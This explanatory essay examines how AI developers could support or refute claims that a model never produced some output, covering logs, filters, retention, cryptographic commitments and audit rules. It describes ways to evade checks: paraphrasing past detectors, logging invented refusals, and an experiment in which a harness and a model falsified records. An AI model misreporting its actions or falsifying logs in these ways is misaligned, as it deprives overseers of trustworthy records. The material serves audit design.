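# What a developer can and cannot prove about what its AI model never produced

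## Four meanings of "our model never produced this"

A negative claim about an AI model is a statement that the model did not or cannot produce a certain output. Developers make such claims when a screenshot of a harmful answer spreads online, or when a regulator asks whether an image generator made illegal pictures. "Our model never produced this" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

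OpenAI made a claim of this kind in 2024. On June 18, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll's software, which had apparently run out of credits for OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The post went viral. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), a case study of the incident, concluded that the message "could not have come from our models" and that someone had probably typed it by hand. The message was not valid JSON, a standard data format, and it got the model's name wrong. A careful forger would have avoided both mistakes. The investigation also found that OpenAI's models had generated earlier posts by the same account, except for an insult in one of them that someone or something had added before posting. Whether the model "produced" that post depends on which words the denial covers.

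### From a request to an output

A hosted model runs on machines its provider controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface for other programs. When a request arrives, the provider's software may screen it and refuse it. Otherwise the software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and feeds them to the model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. The software uses these weights to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished.

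The software usually picks each token at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At T = 0.5, the first rises to 87 percent. At T = 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

A computer generates its "random" numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most current serving software uses. The software generates a noise value for each candidate token from the seed, multiplies the noise by T, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed therefore give the same token.

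The scores themselves vary a little, however. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can change with the number of requests the server is handling at once. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that keeps the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. So a provider that re-enters a disputed prompt and gets a different answer has not shown that the original was fake.

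A safety filter checks the output before or during delivery. Some filters wait for the whole answer and others check every token; *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a filter that works sentence by sentence and releases only the text it has checked. The order of checking and sending matters most when a service streams its answers, showing text to the user as the model generates it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, part of the manual for Amazon's model-hosting service, describes two modes. In the default mode, the filter scans each chunk of text before the user gets it. In the other, the service sends each chunk at once and scans it in the background, so inappropriate text can reach the user before the filter blocks the rest.

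The provider can make a record at any of these steps. It can store the request with its time and account, the model version and seed, the generated tokens, the filter's result and the text it sent. The service will run just as well if the provider stores none of this. Other records may exist outside the provider's control, on the user's device or with a business customer whose app passed the request along.

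### Generated, passed and delivered

"Produced" can refer to any of three events: the model generates an output, the filter approves it, or the service delivers it to the user. These events usually occur together, but there are several ways for some to occur without the others.

| What happened | Generated | Passed by the filter | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer | yes | yes | yes |
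| The filter stops a finished image before the user sees it | yes | no | no |
| The answer appears on screen, then the service withdraws it | yes | no | yes |
| The connection drops after the check | yes | yes | no |
| Someone forges a screenshot | no | no | no |

The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot has shown users answers and then deleted them. Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that the hosted version, when asked about Tiananmen Square, began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock refusal. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a list of Chinese Nobel laureates that vanished as soon as the letters "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, began to appear. If DeepSeek kept only final answers, its log would contain only the refusal, even if a user had taken a genuine screenshot of the deleted text. The company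 could truthfully deny that the text was its final answer, but not that it had shown the text to anyone. The same problem can occur with OpenAI's models. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on filter design, quotes OpenAI's guide as saying that violating content "may briefly appear" in streaming mode, and points out that this is long enough for a screenshot.

With images, the model tends to produce more than users see, because a service can hold a picture back until it has been checked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety report for an image generator released in September 2026, counts blocked and displayed images separately. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures. The main model's result was safe for 77.0 percent of them, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and an unsafe image would have reached the user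 in 1.09 percent. For sexual content, the blocked share was 89.1 percent and the displayed share 0.52 percent. The blocked share is not a count of unsafe images generated, because it may include requests that the safeguards stopped before the model drew anything. These figures bear mainly on the claim that users almost never see such images, which is different from the claim that the model almost never makes them.

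### The four claims

A hypothetical provider serves 1 billion outputs a day, averaging 500 tokens each, or about 11,600 outputs a second and 500 billion tokens a day. That volume is plausible, since people create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. That is over 400 million images a day, before counting any text. One day in March, a screenshot appears on social media that seems to show the provider's chatbot giving a user working instructions for making a nerve agent. The provider replies that its model never produced this.

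In the narrowest sense, the provider claims only that this particular answer did not come from its service. This item claim can be true even if the chatbot gave equally dangerous instructions to somebody else an hour later.

A period claim is a claim that a service produced nothing of a stated kind between two dates. For example, a provider might claim that it delivered no instructions for making nerve agents between March 1 and March 31. That claim covers 31 billion outputs, and somebody has to define such instructions precisely enough to sort them, including borderline cases like a chemistry lesson that stops one step short of a recipe.

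A capability claim says that a model, or the whole system with its filters, cannot produce a stated kind of output, or almost never will. "Almost never" is often the most a developer can say, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. At this provider's scale, if each output independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of containing such instructions, the service would produce them about once a day on average, and the chance of getting through even a single day without one would be about 37 percent. The provider could therefore be right about the rate but wrong to say that the service produced no such instructions in March.

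The broadest reading, the all-copies claim, is that no copy of the model, wherever it runs, ever produced the answer in the screenshot. For a model that has never left the provider's machines, this adds only the copies used for testing and other internal work. It adds far more if the provider has released open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, as DeepSeek has. DeepSeek also released smaller models, built on other companies' open models, that incorporate what its main model had learned. Meyer reports that one of these, running on a laptop, answered questions about Tiananmen that the hosted service cut off. That model was not strictly a copy of the main model, so a provider making an all-copies claim also needs to specify whether altered and derived models count.

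### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

Each of these is a claim that no event in some set is of a certain kind. A single event of that kind makes the claim false, so supporting it requires accounting for the entire set. This is true even of the item claim, which concerns only one text, because the text's absence from a log of the day's outputs is weak evidence if the log might have missed some. Capability claims that state a rate are a partial exception. One set of nerve-agent instructions refutes "the model cannot do this", but refuting "the model does this less than once in a billion outputs" requires a count. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), on models that leak secrets, likewise treats finding one leak, estimating how common leaks are and certifying that no permitted prompt causes one as separate questions.

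A counterexample has to be authentic, and a screenshot alone is weak evidence of that, since anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking the picture. It must also fall within the terms of the claim, so a genuine answer from February doesn't disprove a claim about March.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this asymmetry into a rule with three verdicts. In the worked example, an invented firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. Zhao first narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March 2026 under one version of a written policy. The relevant records come from the agent, the approvals server and the mail gateway. For one email that was sent, the approvals log is complete for the relevant time and contains no approval, so the claim is contradicted whatever the other records show. For another email, the approvals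 log was lost when the firm moved its storage. An approval may have existed, so the verdict on that email is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The claim as a whole would be supported only if every email in scope met the policy and there were evidence that the records had captured all of them. Zhao also proves that the firm's own log can never supply that evidence by itself.

The same rule applies to the screenshot. An authentic record that the service sent the answer would contradict the provider's item claim. Records known to contain every output would support the claim if none matched the answer. If the provider had already deleted that day's records, the claim would probably be undecidable.

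Zhao requires the parties to fix the policy, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule before anyone reaches a verdict. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what a record of a decision must preserve, relies on the same result and also calls for an explicit statement of what the record does not establish. Fixing the terms in advance matters here because "produced" can mean several things. A provider that chose its definition after searching its logs could choose "passed by the filter" if it found that the model had generated the text and the filter had blocked it.

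### Hashes, commitments and the evidence on offer

What a provider can offer often relies on two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. The provider might hash its March log, publish the hash on April 1 and keep the log private. If it later gives the log to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether the log has changed since then. When the data is easy to guess, the provider must mix in a secret random value before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matched, a risk that *AEX* (2026) notes for short requests to a model.

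The hypothetical provider could use several kinds of evidence. It could search its own logs for the text in the screenshot, or ask for someone else's records. It could run the model inside an enclave, a sealed area of a processor, and present the hardware's signed statement of which software was running. It could re-run the disputed request with the original seed, or supply a cryptographic proof of which output the model computed. It could check the text for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the service adds to its outputs, or use a program that tries to recognize machine-written text. It could also have an auditor examine a random sample of the month's outputs, or let outside testers spend weeks trying to make the model give the same instructions.

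## Searching a provider's records for a disputed output

The provider accused over the nerve-agent screenshot would normally start by searching its own logs. It has to transcribe the screenshot, by hand or with character-recognition software, and then look for that text among the 31 billion outputs its service sent in March. It can search in several ways, but methods that can match more heavily edited text also return more false matches.

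### Matching words

The search that takes the fewest resources uses hashes. If the provider stored a hash of each answer as the service sent it, staff can hash the disputed text and look for the same value. A common kind of hash is 32 bytes long, so a month of them would fit in about a terabyte.

However, this search fails if even one character has changed, and a screenshot introduces accidental changes. The app displays bold type where the model generated asterisks, and character-recognition software may read a straight quotation mark as a curly one. The provider can avoid these mismatches by removing formatting, spaces and punctuation from both texts before hashing them. That doesn't help with a cropped screenshot, because nobody can compute the hash of one paragraph from the hash of the whole answer.

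A near-duplicate search breaks each answer into short overlapping runs of words and keeps an index of which answers contain which runs. An answer of 300 words contains 296 runs of five words. If someone changes one word in the middle, five runs change and 291 don't. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of runs the two texts share divided by the total number of distinct runs across the two. Here that is 291/301, or 97 percent.

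Jaccard similarity is misleading for a cropped screenshot. Sixty consecutive words from the answer contain 56 runs, all genuine, but the similarity is only 56/296, or 19 percent. The provider should instead calculate the share of the screenshot's runs that appear in the logged answer, which here is 100 percent. This also works when words have been added, like the insult in the troll account's post that OpenAI investigated in 2024.

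Replacing every fifth word of an output defeats a search for shared five-word runs. Every run then contains a changed word, so the overlap is zero even though 80 percent of the words are the same. A search for shorter runs would still find matches, but many short runs are stock phrases that occur in millions of unrelated answers.

### Matching meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The provider can calculate an embedding for every output and then search for those closest to the disputed text's embedding. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b, treated as arrows. It equals a·b/(|a||b|) and is 1 when the arrows point the same way. A list of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes, which is more than the text of an average answer at this provider. Storing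 the embeddings would add roughly 3 terabytes a day.

Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested searching past outputs by meaning, then a new way to recognize machine-written text. They built a model that rewrites passages and used it to disguise the output of other models. Rewriting reduced the share of texts caught by DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. The researchers then searched a database of 15 million stored outputs for texts similar in meaning to each rewritten passage. This search found 80 to 97 percent of the rewritten passages, depending on the setting, with a threshold that wrongly matched 1 percent of human-written texts.

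The hypothetical provider's March log is about 2,000 times as large as that database. Each extra entry is another chance for a text the model didn't produce to resemble something in the log, so the provider would need a stricter threshold to keep false matches at 1 percent, and would probably miss more paraphrases. But the provider has only one text to check, so staff can read the hundred closest answers themselves and lose only a few minutes to a false match.

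Repeated paraphrasing makes the search even less accurate. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of this kind of search by 75 percent. The survey does not establish whether the text had lost its original meaning by then or the software had failed to recognize it. The difference matters in a dispute about dangerous instructions, because if the fifth version no longer contains them, the search was right not to match it. A user can also assemble a recipe from six chats that each supply a sixth of it, and a search that compares whole answers will probably miss that too.

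A logged answer that closely matches the disputed output in meaning doesn't prove that the output came from it. Two people who ask the same question get similar answers, and both may resemble a textbook. The provider therefore has to decide before it searches whether its denial will cover only the exact words in the screenshot or also any answer that someone could have reworded to produce them.

### Images and video

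An exact hash is nearly useless for a picture that has been online, because social media sites recompress images on upload. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine wide and eight high, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbor to the right, which gives 64 bits. A resized or recompressed copy usually gives nearly the same bits, so the search counts how many bits differ.

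This method produces more false matches as the number of pictures searched grows. Suppose the provider accepts any picture that differs in at most ten bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin flips, about one picture in 100 million would match by chance. A service that makes 400 million images a day would find about four accidental matches for each day of records it searched, or about 124 for all of March. Real pictures would produce more, since many have a bright sky above dark ground, and staff would have to look at each match.

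Cropping the picture, mirroring it or pasting it into a larger one can prevent a perceptual hash from matching it to the original. Image embeddings handle some of these edits better, but they also match different pictures of the same scene.

For video, a provider can apply the same methods to a sample of frames and search the soundtrack separately. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video generator in 2025, it said it had internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy, but it gave no error rate. Filming a screen at an angle and replacing the sound makes both searches harder.

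### Searching by account and time

If the person who posted the screenshot cooperates, the provider can list everything that person's account received that day instead of searching for the text. This works however the answer was reworded. But the provider needs the account holder's name or a narrow time range. At 11,600 outputs a second, a clock in the screenshot that shows the minute still leaves about 700,000 candidates, although searching their text is quick. Cropping out the clock, changing the computer's time or using a second account defeats the search.

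Intermediaries can accidentally make such a search fail. An aggregator such as OpenRouter takes requests through one API and passes them to the companies that run the models. Those companies may see only the aggregator's account. Requests can also pass through more companies than the customer knows about. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a different router that quietly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If the disputed answer had come through that seller, a search for the exact prompt in the screenshot would fail even in a perfect log, because the logged prompt would include the added tokens.

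### What the records leave out

All of these searches fail if the provider no longer has the output, or never had it. Retention periods vary widely between companies and even within one company. In 2025, OpenAI kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. Anthropic announced that year that it would keep consumer chats for five years if the user allowed training on them and for 30 days otherwise. Google's Gemini app deleted chats after 18 months by default, but kept them for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

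Companies may keep suspicious material longer. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep a chat for up to two years if its automated checks flagged a violation. Dangerous answers that the checks missed expire on the normal schedule, so they stop being searchable sooner than the ones the checks caught. An answer that reached a user and ended up in a screenshot is quite likely to be one the checks missed.

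Users shorten these periods by deleting chats. A person could take a genuine screenshot, delete the chat and post the screenshot two months later. By then the provider may have no copy left, unless a court had ordered it to keep deleted chats, as one did with ChatGPT logs in 2025.

Some customers' outputs never enter the log. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. Businesses with confidential data often ask for this arrangement. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter customers can restrict requests to endpoints with ZDR, where an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model. The default setting allows providers that may store data. Whether anyone can search for an output later can therefore depend on one setting in a customer's software.

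Other outputs come from machines whose records the developer may not have. A cloud company may run the model for its own customers and not share their prompts with the developer. A government agency may run it on a classified network that the developer's ordinary staff can't search. At the developer itself, employees test unreleased versions, and training can generate enormous numbers of answers that software scores and then discards. Few of these answers reach the public, but an employee could share a screenshot of one.

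The log may also lack outputs that a filter blocked or withdrew, like the answers that DeepSeek's chatbot deleted from the screen.

### Privacy against evidence

A provider could close many of these gaps by storing everything, but that would leave most users worse off. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and other people may read the stored chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some chats contained sensitive personal information. Storage can also be illegal. For example, China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services prohibit providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user.

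However, a provider cannot search records it has deleted. If it kept a promise to a hospital to retain no data, and someone then posts a screenshot of a lethal dosage recommendation attributed to its model, the provider has no record that could clear it.

The provider could delete the text and keep only hashes of its five-word sequences, and still be able to check whether it had sent a particular passage. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would stop outsiders from testing guesses about what a user was told, though an employee with the key still could. The provider couldn't search the hashes by meaning, because nobody can tell from a hash what a text is about, so it couldn't use them to support a claim that its model produced no nerve-agent instructions during a given period. Storing embeddings as well would allow searches by meaning but reduce privacy considerably, since an embedding preserves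 much of what the text says. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) might reasonably object to either kind of storage.

### Testing a promise to keep nothing

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a large test of how AI providers treat the prompts they receive. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos sent two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are secrets that nobody can use without having seen the text that contains them. The tokens were unique web links and login keys, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos then waited for someone to open a link or try a key.

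Attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests. In the largest breach, they took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. These included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic where it first arrived. At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR (zero data retention).

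Other tokens led to companies rather than thieves. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "zero data retention" or "no data collection". In another case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have read a stored copy, according to The Hacker News.

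Dragos's original report did not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos identified the Chinese company MiniMax as having exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. In its own explanation, published on November 24, MiniMax said its security software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the links. It turned the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Deleting them was probably right for the customers, but it also removed evidence of what the company had kept.

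These cases differ in how strongly they show retention. If a link is opened a second after Dragos sends it, a person or program has read the prompt, but perhaps nobody has stored it. A link opened 24 days later is much better evidence of a stored copy, but that copy may belong to a thief or a reseller, and the provider may have deleted its own on time. A used token can therefore refute the claim that nobody kept the prompt, but refuting a particular company's claim that it kept nothing also requires evidence of who held the copy. MiniMax's own notice supplied that evidence in its case.

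An unused token proves much less. Suppose a provider secretly keeps every prompt, and its software opens one stored link in a thousand. After 1,000 test prompts with one link each, the chance that it has opened none of the links is still about 37 percent. After 10,000, it is less than one in 20,000. A large test would almost certainly catch this provider, but a provider that keeps every prompt and never opens a link would pass a test of any size.

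This also limits what OpenRouter's response can achieve. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It is adapting Dragos's method into ongoing checks, examining network paths for hidden forwarding, and requiring assurances and validation before any of those endpoints regains eligibility. The checks should make careless storage and theft easier to detect, but they can't prove that a provider stores nothing.

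### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the provider runs every search it can on the nerve-agent screenshot, which shows no account name or time. It finds no matching hash, no answer that shares more than a few stock phrases with the text, and nothing similar in meaning except refusals and ordinary chemistry lessons. These results still leave at least eight possible explanations.

| Explanation | Is the item claim true? |
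|---|---|
| Someone forged the screenshot | Yes |
| The text came from another company's model, or from a copy of this one outside the service | Yes, though an all-copies claim might be false |
| A user reworded a genuine answer until the search missed it | Only if the claim is limited to the exact words |
| A cloud partner's customer received the answer | Only if the claim excludes partners |
| A customer with ZDR received the answer | No |
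| The provider sent the answer and later deleted the record on schedule | No |
| The filter withdrew the answer after the user had seen it, and the log kept only the refusal | No |
| The logging software failed, or someone removed the entry | No |

A failed search is still evidence for the provider, and its strength depends on how many of the service's outputs the records cover and how reliably the search recognizes a genuine text. Suppose an investigator initially considers the screenshot equally likely to be genuine or forged. The records cover 80 percent of outputs, and the search would recognize 95 percent of genuine texts among them. It would then miss a genuine text 24 percent of the time (1 − 0.80 × 0.95), so a failed search lowers the probability that the screenshot is genuine from 50 percent to 0.24/1.24, or about 19 percent. If the coverage and recognition rates were both 99 percent,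 the probability would fall to about 2 percent.

Those coverage figures are averages over all outputs. A person looking for nerve-agent instructions has good reason to choose a channel that keeps no records, so the true coverage for this kind of text could be far below 80 percent. The calculation also assumes that the provider searched honestly and that nobody had removed entries beforehand. An outsider can't verify either assumption from the search result. Under Zhao's rule, the verdict on the item claim is undecidable. The auditor should name the records that could change it, such as the cloud partner's logs, the ZDR customers' own logs, and any records on the device used to take the screenshot.

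## Whether the records are complete

Even a perfect search of the March log could miss an answer, because someone may have deleted or changed the entry before the search began, or the service may never have recorded the answer. A log has integrity if nobody has altered or removed entries since the provider committed to them, and it is complete if it captured every event of the stated kind. Cryptography can provide strong evidence of integrity, but evidence of completeness has to come from outside the log.

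### Detecting changes to a log

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 changes that entry's hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry, which changes the last hash. An outsider who kept a copy of the last hash will notice. If no outsider kept one, the provider can rewrite the whole chain and it will pass every check.

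Hash chains are slow to check at this provider's scale. To confirm that an entry from March 1 belongs to the chain, an auditor might have to recompute 31 billion hashes. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

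In this example, a log holds eight answers, and each answer's hash is a number from 00 to 99 to keep the arithmetic short. The software sorts the answers by hash, then builds a tree, combining two numbers x and y by keeping the last two digits of 3x + 7y. Anyone could forge a hash this weak, but the steps are the same as in a real tree.

| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Eight answers | 08, 17, 29, 41, 57, 63, 80, 94 |
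| Pairs | 43, 74, 12, 98 |
| Groups of four | 47, 22 |
| Root | 95 |

The first pair gives 3 × 8 + 7 × 17 = 143, so its value is 43.

The provider then publishes a signed tree head, a short statement that contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The tree head commits the provider to the entire log, as long as everyone receives the same one. A dishonest provider could send different tree heads to a regulator and a journalist, so people who rely on the log have to compare their copies.

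To prove that the answer with hash 57 is in the log, the provider supplies the values 63, 98 and 47. The auditor combines 57 and 63 to get 12, combines 12 and 98 to get 22, and combines 47 and 22 to get 95, which matches the published root. This kind of proof, called an inclusion proof, needs one value for each level of the tree, so it takes 35 values, or about 1.1 kilobytes, for a log of 31 billion entries.

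### Proving that an entry is absent

Suppose the text in the screenshot has the hash 60. In the sorted log, it would come between 57 and 63. The inclusion proof above shows that these two are neighbors, the fifth and sixth entries, so the log does not contain 60. If the two neighbors belonged to different pairs, the provider would supply an inclusion proof for each. The auditor could work out their positions from whether each value went on the left or the right at every step.

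This check only works if the log is sorted. If the provider had put an entry with hash 60 at the far left, 57 and 63 could still be neighbors and the check would pass. So someone has to check the order of all the hashes, or the provider has to prove cryptographically that they are sorted.

A sparse Merkle tree avoids the problem by giving every possible hash a fixed place. With two-digit hashes, there would be 100 places, and the provider would prove that no entry has hash 60 by proving that place 60 is empty. Real hashes of 256 bits require 2^256 places, far too many to store. However, all empty regions of the same size have the same hash, so the software can calculate it once for each size and reuse it.

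In a tree that keeps entries in order of arrival, the provider can prove with a few values that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's. A sorted tree doesn't allow this short proof, because new entries land in the middle. A provider that wants to offer both this proof and the one that sorting allows needs two trees, and an auditor has to check that they contain the same entries.

The auditor now knows that the log with root 95 contains no entry with hash 60, but the service may still have sent the text. The proof would be equally valid if the provider had logged the text with an extra space or had never logged it.

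### Why the provider's own log isn't enough

Zhao proves a general version of this limit for AI agents, models that act through tools such as email. The argument applies equally to chatbot answers. Zhao assumes that the audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all its records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

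Under the same-records lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the auditor would read identical records in a world where the claim is true and a world where it is false. The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other.

An auditor who has only the log, its root and the proof of absence can't tell whether the log is complete. The hypothetical provider's log for March contains 31 billion outputs, none of which gives instructions for a nerve agent. The service may have sent only those outputs, or it may also have sent the answer in the screenshot, which the logging software skipped. The log, root and proof would be the same in either case.

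The coverage corollary extends this to every possible history. If a violating action could be added in any world without changing the independent records, a sound rule can never return "supported". The claim is either already false or could be made false by a violation that leaves the auditor's records unchanged. Zhao applies the same reasoning to signatures, hash chains and checkpoints (copies of a log's hash that an outsider keeps). These protect the entries that the audited party submitted, but they still verify when an action is omitted, because that action never became an entry. The international auditing standard ISA 315 similarly distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the company recorded every event.

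It is generous to assume that the audited party never invents entries. Dropping that assumption doesn't help the provider's case, because the auditor then has more possible histories to rule out, but it does make omissions harder to find. A provider could hide the nerve-agent answer by logging an invented refusal in its place, and the number of entries would still match the number of requests.

The assumption about independent writers is harder to satisfy. Zhao counts a gateway run by another team at the same company as independent. That may be enough to check whether an AI agent has reported all its emails, but a regulator investigating the company would reasonably want a record from outside it. An independent record can also fail to show whether the agent took an action. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and the mail gateway's log lists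 four. A person may have used the same account, so the gateway's log doesn't establish that the agent sent the fourth.

Zhao's definition of soundness also allows no errors, so "undecidable" applies both to a log with large known gaps and to one that engineers have tested for years. An auditor who accepts a small risk of error can conclude more, but needs an estimate of how much the log misses, and that estimate must come from evidence outside the log.

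The theorem does not rule out mechanisms that would make an unrecorded answer impossible or visible. Two examples are a gateway that every answer has to pass through and an enclave that cannot release an answer without logging it.

### An experiment with false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between integrity and truth on working software. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually write the only record of what happened. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

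The researchers added a hash chain to the records of one harness, a coding assistant called aider, and made the harness write false records as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. One program copied every message between the harness and the model, and another noted each process that started and each file that changed. They compared this ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything only in the record was an invention or a rewrite. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods. Only the 14 omissions directly illustrate Zhao's theorem, because the audited party in the theorem's model never invents anything.

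These cases were easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before any runs, then made one change in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the changes. In 84 unaltered records, it never wrongly reported an invention or a rewrite.

It did find omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies, for example when a reply contained several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the resulting records revealed a gap. An AI provider's log could accidentally lose answers in the same way.

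Careful reading didn't make up for the missing ledger. When Dai and colleagues gave AI examiners altered and unaltered records, the best examiner flagged 49 percent of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people caught 37 percent of the altered records.

Comparing two records can also fail. The researchers gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to slip false text into the harness's records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence passed the original check, which tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter check, which let each sentence in the ledger match only one in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. An auditor comparing a provider's log with a customer's should likewise match answers one to one. Otherwise, the provider could hide a missing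 answer by listing an ordinary one twice.

The person who keeps the ledger could falsify it too. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. If the provider's honesty is in dispute, the customer's copies are the independent evidence instead. However, the experiment covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, a much smaller scale than a service that sends 11,600 outputs a second.

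### Recording refusals

A provider can also log each request before deciding how to respond, so that auditors can match the outputs against the logged requests. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for these logs. It is an individual draft, with no formal standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. SCITT is an IETF framework for registering signed statements in a log that a separate operator runs. Kamimura's motivating case is the chatbot Grok, which generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. Outsiders could not check whether the system had refused any requests.

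When a request arrives, the service must create an "attempt" entry before any safety check begins. The entry contains the time and a hash of the prompt, but not the prompt itself. The service then records an outcome, which is a denial, a generation or an error. Every attempt must have exactly one outcome, so an auditor can check that

attempts = denials + generations + errors.

Suppose a service registers 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 955 generations and 5 errors. If an employee deletes the entry for one embarrassing generation, its attempt has no outcome and the auditor will notice. If the employee also deletes the attempt, the totals become 999, 40, 954 and 5, and the number of attempts still equals the number of outcomes. Kamimura points this out and says detecting such a deletion requires a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as the separate operator's log.

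That commitment protects an entry only after the service has registered it. The draft suggests daily registration for voluntary use, registration within minutes for companies with legal duties to keep logs, and registration within seconds for the highest assurance. A service that registers its entries once a day could have hours to remove the entries for an attempt and its outcome. Even with immediate registration, the service might never create an entry for the attempt. The draft states that a valid refusal record "does not prove that no unlogged generation occurred". The scheme also offers no protection if the service and the log's operator collude.

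The format has other gaps when used to check a negative claim. The output's hash is optional, and without it nobody can search the records for the text in a screenshot. Hashes alone wouldn't show how many of the 955 generations were dangerous. The format also allows only one outcome, which doesn't neatly describe an answer that appears on screen and then disappears, as has happened with DeepSeek's chatbot. The draft is more useful for showing that a service logged a refusal of a particular request. As of October 2026, Kamimura knew of no implementations outside the organization that published the draft.

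### Records that customers keep

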